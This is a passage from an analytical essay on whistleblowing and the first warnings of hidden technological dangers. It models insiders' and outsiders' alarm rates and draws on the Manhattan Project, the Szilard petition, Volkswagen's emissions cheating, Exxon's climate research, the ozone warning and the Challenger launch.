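The Manhattan Project was among the strictest cases of secrecy in history. In 1942 about eight physicists were meeting at Berkeley, in California, when Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can react and release energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough to start this reaction, the energy might heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, described the meeting in a 1991 interview that Horgan (2015) published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Robert Oppenheimer took the question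 to his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Bethe did a calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Emil Konopinski and others later did the calculation more thoroughly at Los Alamos.

A bomb contains a lot of inert material, which soaks up heat, so the air or water around it reaches only about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there the most likely reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. A star also holds its heat because radiation escapes from it very slowly, while the small hot region around a bomb loses its heat almost at once. Bethe (1946) gave this explanation in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that scientists from the project had founded. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes a technical report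 from the same year, which concluded that radiation losses would exceed the energy gained however hot the air became.

People still disagree about how much risk Compton was willing to take. In a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with him. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. AI Impacts calculates that this threshold meant about 7,000 expected deaths, given the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, which would make the risk nine times smaller. Bethe rejected the story in 1976, writing that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible".

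AI Impacts thinks Buck's account is probably right, because Compton lived for three more years and never disputed it. That is weak evidence, since people leave many magazine articles uncorrected. Bethe also offered an explanation that fits both versions: Compton had not seen his calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and went on worrying. If so, Compton may have had a threshold in mind while the physicists who had done the calculations saw no risk to compare with it. But Bethe had been less categorical in earlier years. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and in 1946 he wrote that a detailed study would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb.

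Within seven months of the bombing of Hiroshima, outsiders were debating whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, which is earlier than most accounts suggest. Bethe's article of March 1946 opens by mentioning "much public discussion" of the question, and he was answering letters from many scientists about it. *Science* ran a piece on the subject that June, according to *The fear of a nuclear fire that would consume Earth* (2023), which also shows that people had speculated about such a fire long before there was a bomb. AI Impacts dates public knowledge to many years after the war, and Inside Science credits Buck's article with bringing the question to public attention. Bethe's article did not mention the discussion at Berkeley, and a wide readership learned only in 1959 that the bomb's builders had worried about the danger.

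This suggests that the outsiders' *k* was low during the war mainly because they did not know that anyone was building a bomb. Once they knew, many of them thought of the question for themselves. By then, insiders had already taken whatever risk there was by conducting the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion.

Although the physicists were right, Ord criticises how they reached their answer. Secrecy ruled out any external review, and the reviewers badly wanted the bomb to work. He points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because the Los Alamos scientists had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. He thinks the bomb project should have set up a separate team to argue for stopping. Castle Bravo shows that excellent physicists can leave out a reaction that matters, but it casts less doubt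 on the ignition result, because Bethe had a check that did not depend on the project's calculations. The main elements in air and water are also abundant in stars, where they do not explode. An outside physicist could have made the same check in 1942 if anyone had been allowed to ask one.

### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

Scientists in the Manhattan Project warned internally about the danger of nuclear war several times before the bomb was used, though they had little encouragement to do so. Ord recounts that in 1941 Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the government's wartime research, told the atomic scientists not to consider, discuss or suggest policy.

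Seven people at the Chicago laboratory wrote the best-known warning, dated 11 June 1945. James Franck chaired the committee, which included Donald Hughes, J. J. Nickson, Eugene Rabinowitch, Glenn Seaborg, J. C. Stearns and Leo Szilard. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued in *The Franck Report* that the United States could not keep its lead for more than a few years, since other countries already understood the basic science. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make it hard to win the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons, and that an arms race would follow. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They described themselves as a small group who for five years had been aware of "a grave danger" of which "the rest of mankind is unaware".

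The first page carried a warning that the Espionage Act prohibited showing the contents to any unauthorised person. Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June for Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide falsely told him that Stimson was out of town, so he left it with an assistant. Compton attached a note criticising Franck's committee for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. Nobody knows whether Stimson read the report. Stimson's advisory committee had already recommended, on 1 June, using the bomb on Japan without warning. Rabinowitch later compared the experience to being surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

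Szilard, who had kept the chain reaction secret in the 1930s, then drafted a petition to President Truman. The first version, dated 3 July, asked Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. It drew 59 signatures in Chicago, according to an introduction to *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), but he never submitted it. In a cover letter of 4 July, sent with copies to colleagues at other sites, he pointed out that people were condemning Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis. He softened the text to win more support. The 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

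Seventy people in Chicago signed Szilard's petition, including Szilard himself and the physicist Eugene Wigner. Twenty of them were research assistants or held posts with "junior" in the title. Wigner took a copy to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project produced uranium for the bomb. Howard Gest, who signed there as a young chemist, later went through the government's file on the petition. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counts at least 67 Oak Ridge signatures on a separate text that asked for a demonstration before the bomb was used. His total is about 152, which includes 18 signatures on an intermediate draft and 67, rather than 70, on the final Chicago version.

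More might have signed the petition if they had had the chance. Military authorities stopped it at Oak Ridge because it implied that a usable bomb was nearly ready, and at Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also enforced compartmentalisation, telling each worker only what the job required. The project employed over 125,000 people at its peak. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) explains that many of them did not know they were making a bomb, so relatively few could consider signing. In the model's terms, Groves had cut the insiders' *k* as well as their *s*. Most of his workforce were organisation insiders who knew little more about the danger than the public did.

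Szilard wanted the petition to go straight to the President, but his colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. He gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Nichols to Groves, and Groves to Stimson's office, where it arrived on 1 August. Truman was still in Europe. Stimson's assistant, George Harrison, put it in the secret file, and Truman never saw it. (James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, had turned Szilard away in the spring over an earlier memorandum. Ord mistakenly says the petition stopped with Byrnes.) The bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. According to an official memorandum of 1946, forwarding the petition would have served "no useful purpose" because the proper authorities had already settled the matter.

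An internal warning can also change as it moves up. Nichols sent Groves the petition along with the results of a poll of the Chicago scientists. In the poll, 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, and 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender. Nichols later added these together and wrote that 61% had favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. A 1960 magazine report instead added the 46% to those who wanted a demonstration in the United States and concluded that 72% had wanted a demonstration before any full use, but only Nichols's reading went to the people in charge.

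An open debate probably would not have changed the decision. Gest agrees with the historian Barton Bernstein that by 1945 the project had too much momentum. But the scientists' behaviour after Hiroshima suggests that secrecy, rather than a lack of concern, had kept them from speaking publicly. The government announced the bomb in August and published a technical account of it within a week. In September scientists from the Chicago laboratory founded the *Bulletin*, and in October Rabinowitch and John Simpson, who had signed the petition, argued in *Life* magazine that scientists had a duty to warn the public. Within three months, the same people, with much the same knowledge, had gone from writing secret memoranda to writing in a mass-circulation magazine. The end of the war also made it easier to speak, so the lifting of secrecy cannot explain all of the change.

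Officials continued to control the record of the earlier warnings. Szilard tried to publish his petition soon after Hiroshima, but Groves had it reclassified as secret. In a letter to Szilard, itself stamped "Secret", the sender guessed that Groves did not want readers to learn of dissension in the project. The government did not release the petition until 1958. It let the *Bulletin* print a censored version of the Franck Report in May 1946. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, compared the versions and found that several of the cuts were purely political. He later deciphered one sentence that a censor had inked out and typed over. It appears to express a fear that early, unannounced use of the bomb would make other nations see America as "a nascent Germany".

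It is less clear how much the petitioners suffered. Groves looked for evidence that would let him punish Szilard, and wrote to Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, but found nothing. Few of the signers continued in weapons work. Many could not get security clearance, though others did not want such work. Gene Dannen, whose edition of Szilard's petition adds the signers' jobs, found two government lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and gave the dates when many of them left. He infers that officials used the lists for retaliation. Ord goes further and writes that Groves fired many of the signers. The lists are consistent with Ord's claim, but laboratories were also cutting staff after the war.

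Some insiders broke the Manhattan Project's secrecy. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. The Soviets had also noticed as early as 1940 that prominent American physicists had stopped publishing. Secrecy hid the bomb from the public much better than from a foreign government that was looking for the secret. A model of how secrets escape will predict that the public hears sooner than it does, because leaks to spies don't alert the public.

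### Who exposed corporate fraud

The Manhattan Project is only one case, and an army at war kept it secret. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied enough cases of corporate fraud to allow a count. They began with lawsuits that shareholders had brought against American companies with at least $750 million in assets. Lawyers file such suits after almost any scandal that hurts a share price, so the records should include most of the large frauds that came to light. They dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that companies had settled for small sums, then searched news reports and legal documents to trace each remaining fraud.

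The article that appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010 gives somewhat different figures from the working paper of 2007, which people still quote:

| Who exposed the fraud | 2010 article | 2007 working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | 19% |
| Regulators of particular industries | 13% | 16% |
| The media | 13% | 14% |
| Auditors | 10% | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% | 6% |

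Others, such as investors and analysts, revealed the rest, and the shares again exclude frauds that companies disclosed themselves. Employees lead only slightly in either version, and auditors have a smaller role in the later figures. Financial regulators and auditors, whose job was to look for fraud, revealed fewer cases than journalists and employees combined.

We can also use the model to estimate how much difference rewards made in health care. Outside health care, employees have a 14% chance of being first, so their alarm rate is 0.14 / 0.86 = 0.16 times everyone else's. In health care, they have a 41% chance, so their rate is 0.41 / 0.59 = 0.69 times everyone else's. If everyone else's rate is the same in both settings, employees raise the alarm about four times as often where there are rewards. If that rate is 0.5 a year, the expected wait for an alarm falls from about 21 months to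 14. Unlike secrecy, a reward can therefore both make insiders more likely to be first and bring the alarm forward. The economists also found no sign that rewards produced more frivolous lawsuits.

Fraud resembles a concealed technological danger in some ways. Managers hide it, employees learn of it through their work, and the first person to speak up takes a personal risk. The study is good evidence that most people who know about a harm don't expose it, and that incentives affect whether they do.

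The research on fraud is much weaker evidence of how often anyone would warn of a catastrophe. An employee who finds false accounts knows that a crime has happened and can hand over documents to prove it. An engineer who thinks that a machine has a one in a thousand chance of killing millions has only an argument, and colleagues may honestly disagree with it. The reward scheme also depends on money that a court can recover after the event. If a warning prevents a disaster, there is nothing to recover, and it may be impossible to prove that there would have been a disaster. Frauds also tend to come to light even when no insider reports them, because a company that has invented its profits eventually runs out of cash. The economists could therefore include cases in which every insider had kept quiet, whereas a catastrophe that nobody warned about might leave no one alive to study it.

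### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From 2006, engineers at Volkswagen, the German carmaker, wrote software to cheat American emissions tests. They could not make a new diesel engine meet the limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, at a price the company would accept. The software turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected the conditions of a laboratory test and turned them down on the road.

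Many people at Volkswagen knew about the emissions cheating. In the statement of facts for its 2017 guilty plea in the United States, the company admitted that engineers objected in 2006 and that a manager let the work continue and told them not to get caught. It also admitted that about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi destroyed documents when an investigation was coming. None of these people raised a public alarm in about nine years.

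That silence is less surprising than it looks. At Grimes's highest estimate of the chance that one person leaks a secret in a year, 2.5 in 10,000, a group of 40 would leak at a rate of

40 × 0.00025 = 0.01 a year

which gives about a 9% chance of any leak in nine years. More than 40 people may have known, and Grimes's figures are rough, but a company does not need extraordinary discipline to keep a secret of this size.

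Researchers found the excess pollution while trying to show what stricter rules could achieve. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, expected American diesels to be cleaner than European ones and paid engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. Gregory Thompson, Daniel Carder and colleagues published the results in May 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, though both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the equipment or ordinary driving.

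The engineers had raised the first public alarm about the pollution, though they did not accuse anyone of cheating. Californian and federal regulators asked Volkswagen to explain. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested them again and found that the excess pollution remained. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee, against his managers' instructions, told the Californian regulators that the cars behaved differently in tests. This insider's warning came 15 months after the engineers' report. The federal Environmental Protection Agency made the cheating public on 18 September 2015. About 11 million cars around the world had the cheating software.

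Volkswagen kept its insiders' knowledge of the software secret, but the secrecy failed because the company could not hide its cars' exhaust emissions from outsiders.

### Dangers that leave a trace

The model can include secrecy by giving outsiders two ways to notice a danger. Let *a* be the yearly chance that an outsider learns of the danger from inside information, and *m* the yearly chance that an outsider finds it by measuring its effects. When both are small, the outsiders' *k* is close to *a* + *m*. Secrecy lowers *a* but does not change *m*.

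Secrecy gives insiders less of a lead when outsiders can measure the danger's effects. In the example at the start of this section, secrecy had cut the outsiders' *k* to 0.0001, and insiders were first two times in three. If the danger also has effects that outsiders can measure, with an *m* of 0.0005, the outsiders' alarm rate rises to 1,000 × 0.0006 × 0.5 = 0.3 a year. The insiders' rate is still 0.1, because they know just as much as before and face the same penalties. Their chance of being first falls from 67% to 25%, and the expected wait falls from 6.7 years to 2.5.

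The cases fit this reasonably well. Before July 1945 no bomb had exploded, and physicists outside the project could not have assessed the risk of igniting the air or the risk of an arms race. Fraudulent companies had to publish accounts, which journalists and investors could check against outside evidence. Volkswagen's cars polluted on public roads, where outsiders could measure the emissions. But insiders who know about a danger first do not always warn the public, and the wartime physicists kept their warnings inside the government.

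A trace also does little good unless somebody looks for it. Volkswagen had been selling the cars in the United States for more than four years before researchers from West Virginia University tested them on the road with portable instruments. Regulators had been measuring similar cars throughout that time, but only in a laboratory, under conditions that Volkswagen's engineers knew in advance. Outsiders need to be able to take measurements that the organisation cannot prepare for. They could do so with a car that anyone can buy, but not with, for example, an AI model that a company has not released.

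The trace also has to appear early enough for outsiders to act on it. Exhaust fumes do their damage gradually, so a measurement in 2014 could still prevent much of the harm. If an atomic bomb had been able to ignite the atmosphere, outsiders would have had nothing to measure until the fire had started, when it was too late to prevent the harm.

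## University scientists and company scientists

Volkswagen could fire the engineers who knew about its software, but not the West Virginia University engineers who measured the exhaust. University and company scientists also tend to work on technologies of different ages and see different evidence, so any difference in how often they warn the public may not be due to who employs them.

### What an employer changes

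Universities hire and promote scientists largely for what they publish, so a professor who discovers a danger has a professional reason to announce it. Tenure makes it hard for a university to dismiss a professor over an unwelcome paper. A good reputation elsewhere also helps, because another university may offer the professor a job.

A company usually owns what its scientists find and typically has them sign confidentiality agreements, so an employee who goes public may face a lawsuit as well as dismissal. Managers may also read papers before scientists submit them to a journal. An employee who holds shares loses savings if a warning lowers the share price. Because company documents may become evidence in court, lawyers may advise staff not to put their worries in writing, which would discourage internal warnings too.

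Nearly all of this affects *s*, the willingness to speak publicly. But universities have interests of their own. A moratorium hurts a biologist whose grant pays for a risky technique, and the students working on it. Stanford applied for its recombinant DNA patent while the moratorium was in force, and the four physicists who cleared the Brookhaven collider were all academics. Whether a scientist's work depends on the technology going ahead may matter more than who employs the scientist.

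If company scientists do speak less often, the effect on the public depends heavily on who else has the knowledge. Suppose that 100 insiders can judge a danger and each has a 5% chance per year of noticing it. One in ten university scientists who notice will speak, but only one in a hundred company scientists will. If outsiders raise no alarm at all, then:

| University scientists among the 100 | Combined alarm rate per year | Expected wait |
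|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 20 years |
| 10 | 0.095 | 10.5 years |
| 50 | 0.275 | 3.6 years |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2 years |

Replacing ten company scientists with university scientists nearly halves the wait for the first warning, and those ten university scientists are slightly more likely to give it than the other 90 combined. So the silence of company staff delays a public warning most when nobody at a university has the same information.

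### Exxon's climate research

Climate science offers the closest comparison, because university and company scientists knew much the same things at the same time. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications from Exxon and its successor, ExxonMobil, and found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, and academics had collaborated on 11 of those 12.

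Supran and his co-authors compared each of the 16 projected trends with the temperatures that followed. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten were accurate by this measure, and 12 were accurate once Supran's team allowed for differences between the projected and actual changes in the factors driving the warming. On average, the company's scientists had projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 projections by university and government scientists.

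They also calculated a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and zero is no better than assuming that temperatures would not change. The company's projections averaged 67% and the other 18 averaged 69%. The projections that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

Academics helped to build most of the company's models, which makes the close agreement less surprising. Supran and colleagues had funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard, and two of them had advised on lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns to sell oil shares. These ties are a reason to read their comments on Exxon's motives carefully, but they matter less for the calculations, which other researchers can repeat from public documents.

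Scientists outside Exxon knew that carbon dioxide could warm the Earth at least as early as Exxon's own scientists did. Advisers to President Johnson described the warming in a public report in 1965. In March 1977 the climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell Jr. published a graph showing that carbon dioxide could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Four months later James Black, an Exxon scientist, showed the same graph to the company's top managers. A 1982 briefing with Exxon's own projection went to many managers, but its label restricted it to "authorized company use only".

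The two groups later told the public very different things. In 1988, the year Hansen addressed Congress, an internal Exxon memo contained a proposal to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about an enhanced greenhouse effect. Between 1979 and 1985, ten internal reports and one published paper had given estimates of when scientists would be able to detect human-caused warming, and the middle estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, announced in 1995 that scientists had detected it. In 2000 the company was still telling the public that science could not confirm any significant warming from fossil fuels.

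Exxon did this while publishing some of its science. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed publications. The most accurate projection by the first measure, with a skill score of 99%, came from a 1985 chapter that Martin Hoffert, an academic, and Brian Flannery of Exxon wrote for a US Department of Energy volume. Anyone could have read it, though few people outside the field would have recognised it as a warning. Managers can let scientists publish technical papers and still decide what the company tells the public.

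In the model, the two groups had a similar *k* but a very different *s*. The company scientists' *s* may have been low partly because university and government scientists had already spoken. The public gains very little when a chemist risks a career to repeat what is already in the journals. Exxon's silence did not delay the first alarm, because others had already raised it. Its public denials may have delayed belief in the alarm, but the model stops at the first warning and cannot measure that.

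### The ozone warning

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were already well established when two university chemists found that they were harmful. A chemist at General Motors had discovered them in 1928, and manufacturers valued them because they were not poisonous, did not burn and seemed not to react with anything. By the 1970s they were in refrigerators, air conditioners and, above all, aerosol cans.

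Sherwood Rowland, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, learned at a meeting in January 1972 that the amount of CFCs in the air roughly matched all the CFCs the industry had ever made, according to *Ozone Warning*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times profile of him. He wondered where the gases would end up, and in June 1973 he invited Mario Molina, a postdoctoral researcher, to look into it. Neither had a background in atmospheric chemistry.

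They found that CFCs survive for decades because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. The molecules drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second releases the chlorine atom to react with another, so a single atom can destroy as many as 100,000 ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Molina and Rowland calculated that CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, and that at current rates of production their concentration would reach 10 to 30 times its existing level. The gases take so long to reach the stratosphere that any damage would keep growing for some time after production stopped, which made an early warning especially important.

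Their paper appeared in *Nature* in June 1974. The Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere, in *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), dated the first scientific report of concern about CFCs and ozone to that month. The public heard little until September, when the two chemists held a press conference at an American Chemical Society meeting and Rowland warned that a tenth of the ozone layer could disappear within 50 years. According to *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987), they also issued a 150-page report through their funder to avoid waiting for referees. That funder, the US Atomic Energy Commission, did not sell refrigerants. A company chemist would have needed a manager's agreement to do much of this.

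The manufacturers called the theory "purely speculative" and suggested that natural causes such as volcanoes probably explained any loss of ozone. In 1975 DuPont, the largest producer, took out a full-page advertisement asking for more facts before "a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence", according to *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. *Du Pont*, a critical case study, quotes the company's promise to stop production if the chemicals proved harmful, and its chairman calling the theory "a load of rubbish" in July 1975. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, but DuPont did not promise to phase them out altogether until March 1988, nearly 14 years after the paper.

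Speaking out hurt Rowland professionally, though his university did not punish him. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that organisers of professional meetings withdrew invitations and that, after 1978, government and industry panels rarely asked him to take part. He joined the National Academy of Sciences in 1978, and by 1988 he was managing $800,000 in federal research grants. The industry could damage his standing with people who depended on it, but it did not control his salary or his main source of research money.

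The company chemists may have kept silent about the chlorine reaction, or they may not have noticed it. An account in the trade journal Perfumer & Flavorist mentions a "substantial expansion" of the industry's research programme in 1974, so manufacturers were already studying their products in some way. But nothing in the accounts of the dispute suggests that they had worked out the reaction. Unless they had, this is not a case of insiders staying silent, which is an important difference from Exxon's.

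If the manufacturers' chemists had not noticed, the university mainly contributed to *k*. Rowland told the newspaper that he liked to start on something new every few years to avoid getting "in a rut". He could spend a year wondering about a gas that nobody had asked him to study. A company chemist whose job was to improve refrigerants had less reason to ask what happened to them decades after the sale. A danger can therefore stay hidden without anybody suppressing a warning, because employers direct clever people to other questions.

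The industry's denial does not prove that its scientists were lying. In 1974 the theory was a calculation, and nobody had measured a loss of ozone. In his preface to Rowland and Molina's *The CFC-Ozone Puzzle* (2000), Karim Ahmed recalls that even the most sceptical critics, including scientists in the chemical industry, began to concede after researchers discovered the Antarctic ozone hole. Company scientists may have demanded more evidence than others because of who paid them, but they eventually responded to it.

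### The night before the Challenger launch

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, noticed a danger and objected strongly, but the public heard about it only after seven people had died. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments against hot gas. From December 1982, NASA classed the O-rings as a part with no back-up whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

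Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, inspected boosters that had flown in January 1985 after several very cold days and found that hot gas had blown past the first seal in two joints. A test that March compressed an O-ring between two plates and then pulled the plates slightly apart. At 38°C the rubber stayed in contact with the plates. At 24°C it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 10°C for more than ten minutes. On real flights, the known leaks happened within about 0.6 seconds of ignition.

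In *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly recalls that Thiokol's engineering managers thought these results too sensitive to release. NASA, the customer, did not see them until July. At the end of that month, Boisjoly warned the vice president of engineering in *Memo from R. M. Boisjoly to R. K. Lund* (1985) that a failed joint would mean "a catastrophe of the highest order". His boss agreed and stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE". In October, Boisjoly described the joint to about 130 outside experts at a conference, but NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, had instructed him not to say how urgent the problem was. None of the experts offered a suggestion. They were qualified to judge the danger, but the instruction made it harder for them to notice.

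On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that temperatures well below freezing were forecast for the next morning's launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later used testimony to reconstruct what happened next. Robert Ebeling called the engineers together and telephoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, who had NASA set up a conference call. At about 8:45 that evening, Eastern time, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson were among those who presented the evidence. Robert Lund, who had received the July memo, gave the company's recommendation against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest O-ring temperature on any previous flight.

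Two NASA managers at Marshall objected to the recommendation. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by it, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, argued that the data did not support a temperature limit. By his own account, he may also have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The engineers' evidence was incomplete, since gas had also passed a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C). When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, and that he had been trying to get more data since October. In his account for the Online Ethics Center, he recalls that his general manager gave him "a scolding look" for admitting this to the customer.

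Thiokol's team then left the call for half an hour to talk privately. Thompson sketched the joint again and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Joe Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, all managers, decided to recommend the launch. Kilminster read out their reasons at about 11 p.m. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, nobody spoke. McDonald kept arguing with NASA staff in Florida, without success.

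Thiokol's objections did not reach Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, who headed the launch decision chain, or Gene Thomas, the launch director. Mulloy spoke to Aldrich by phone that night about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Challenger broke up shortly after lift-off the next morning. Thomas told the commission that NASA would not have launched if he had known about the objections.

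The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that NASA's remarks had influenced him much, and Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider. Lund said that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a booster was ready, but that evening its staff found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, which they couldn't do.

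Boisjoly's testimony also helps explain why he didn't go further. He believed managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer's advice, so he saw no point in doing more. Protection from dismissal or a lawsuit would not have changed that belief. He had little time that night, but he had written the memo predicting loss of life six months earlier. After the investigation, Thiokol moved McDonald to work with less NASA contact because the company feared friction with the agency.

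The case is strong evidence that a business relationship can stop an alarm, but it cannot show that university scientists would have behaved better, because no university group had the test results. Working for the government did not make people speak publicly either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Reportedly Was Told of Peril in Rocket Boosters*, a NASA analyst wrote in a July 1985 memo that failure of the seals "would certainly be catastrophic", but the public learned of the memo from a newspaper after the accident.

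### Employer or age of the technology

Technologies often begin in universities and move to companies once there is money to make, so a list of warnings can make the employer look important when it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that insiders are first in 80% of cases involving new technologies and 20% of cases involving old ones, whoever employs them. Universities hold nine new technologies and one old one, and companies hold one new and nine old. Then insiders are first

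at universities: (9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 10 = 74% of the time

at companies: (1 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.2) / 10 = 26% of the time

University insiders appear nearly three times as likely as company insiders to warn before outsiders do, even though the employer makes no difference. Recombinant DNA and the Volkswagen software would fit this pattern. Insiders warned about recombinant DNA, a new technique at universities, but not about the Volkswagen software, which was inside a product that companies had sold for decades.

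Climate and ozone are more useful cases because both involve old technologies. People had burned oil for more than a century and used CFCs for over 40 years when university scientists warned about them, so scientists don't need to be working on something new to speak out. In the climate case, university and company scientists also had nearly the same science, and one from each group even wrote a chapter together. This makes climate the best evidence here that employment itself affects what people tell the public, although people who choose to work for an oil company may differ from those who don't.

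Many Manhattan Project physicists were professors, but they kept their warnings inside the government while the secrecy lasted. An academic career gives a scientist little freedom to speak about work done under someone else's rules. A new technology developed mainly inside companies, as advanced AI now is, would make it easier to tell the two explanations apart than most of these older cases do.

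The university scientists are also hard to classify as insiders or outsiders. Rowland and Molina were outsiders to the CFC industry and newcomers to atmospheric chemistry, though by the time they published they had done enough work in the field to count as insiders there. Rowland called himself a whistleblower, but he had never worked for a CFC manufacturer. Hansen was plainly an insider to climate science and an outsider to the oil business. The first warning about ozone came from insiders if the field is the study of the harm, but from outsiders if it is the making of the product. Counting these scientists as insiders makes university insiders look outspoken, when the real contrast may be between people inside and outside an industry.

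University scientists who take an industry's money could help separate these possibilities, since they have academic jobs and a financial tie to the product. *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, in Physics Today, reports that CFC companies began paying for part of the ozone research after 1974. In a 1986 position statement, DuPont was still citing the work it had sponsored. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the theory despite this funding, but it let the manufacturers argue that everyone should wait for more results. To learn whether it also discouraged any scientists from speaking out, a researcher would have to compare those who took the money with similar scientists who didn't, including what each group chose not to study.

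Studying scientists as they change employers would be even better. One scientist who testified for DuPont had studied atmospheric ozone at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration before joining the company in 1983. He later spent two years on loan to the United Nations Environment Programme. He kept his knowledge each time he moved, so a change in his public statements would be hard to attribute to a difference in what he knew. One career proves little, particularly since the evidence on ozone was also changing in those years, but a few hundred like it could show how much of scientists' silence is due to their jobs.

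## Career stage, job security and the fear of being wrong

People with the same employer and the same data can disagree about whether to warn anyone. When Robert Pollack objected to the tumour-virus experiment in 1971, the student Janet Mertz gave it up, while Paul Berg, who ran the laboratory, at first saw no real danger. Rank and job security might explain such differences, but there are reasonable arguments for expecting either the junior or the senior person to speak up.

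Junior scientists have spent fewer years on a technology, so they lose less by concluding that it is dangerous. They also tend to do the hands-on work, so they tend to see odd results first. But a supervisor can damage a junior's career with a lukewarm reference, and a journalist may ignore a student. Senior scientists are harder to dismiss and get published more easily, but they may have built their reputations on the technology and may be friends with the people in charge of it. Someone who is retiring or about to resign has the least to lose, though a confidentiality agreement can still apply after they leave.

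In the model, career stage mostly changes *s*, the chance that someone who has noticed a danger will speak publicly. Hands-on work raises the juniors' *k*, their yearly chance of noticing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field has 80 junior and 20 senior insiders. Each junior has a 6% chance per year of noticing the danger and a 2% chance of then speaking. For each senior, the chances are 3% and 15%. The alarm rates are

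juniors: 80 × 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.096 a year

seniors: 20 × 0.03 × 0.15 = 0.09 a year

A senior insider who notices the danger is more than seven times as likely to speak as a junior who does, yet the first insider to speak is slightly more likely to be junior. So we can't tell from a list of famous warners whether seniority makes people more outspoken unless we also know how many people at each level stayed silent.

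### Rank and length of service

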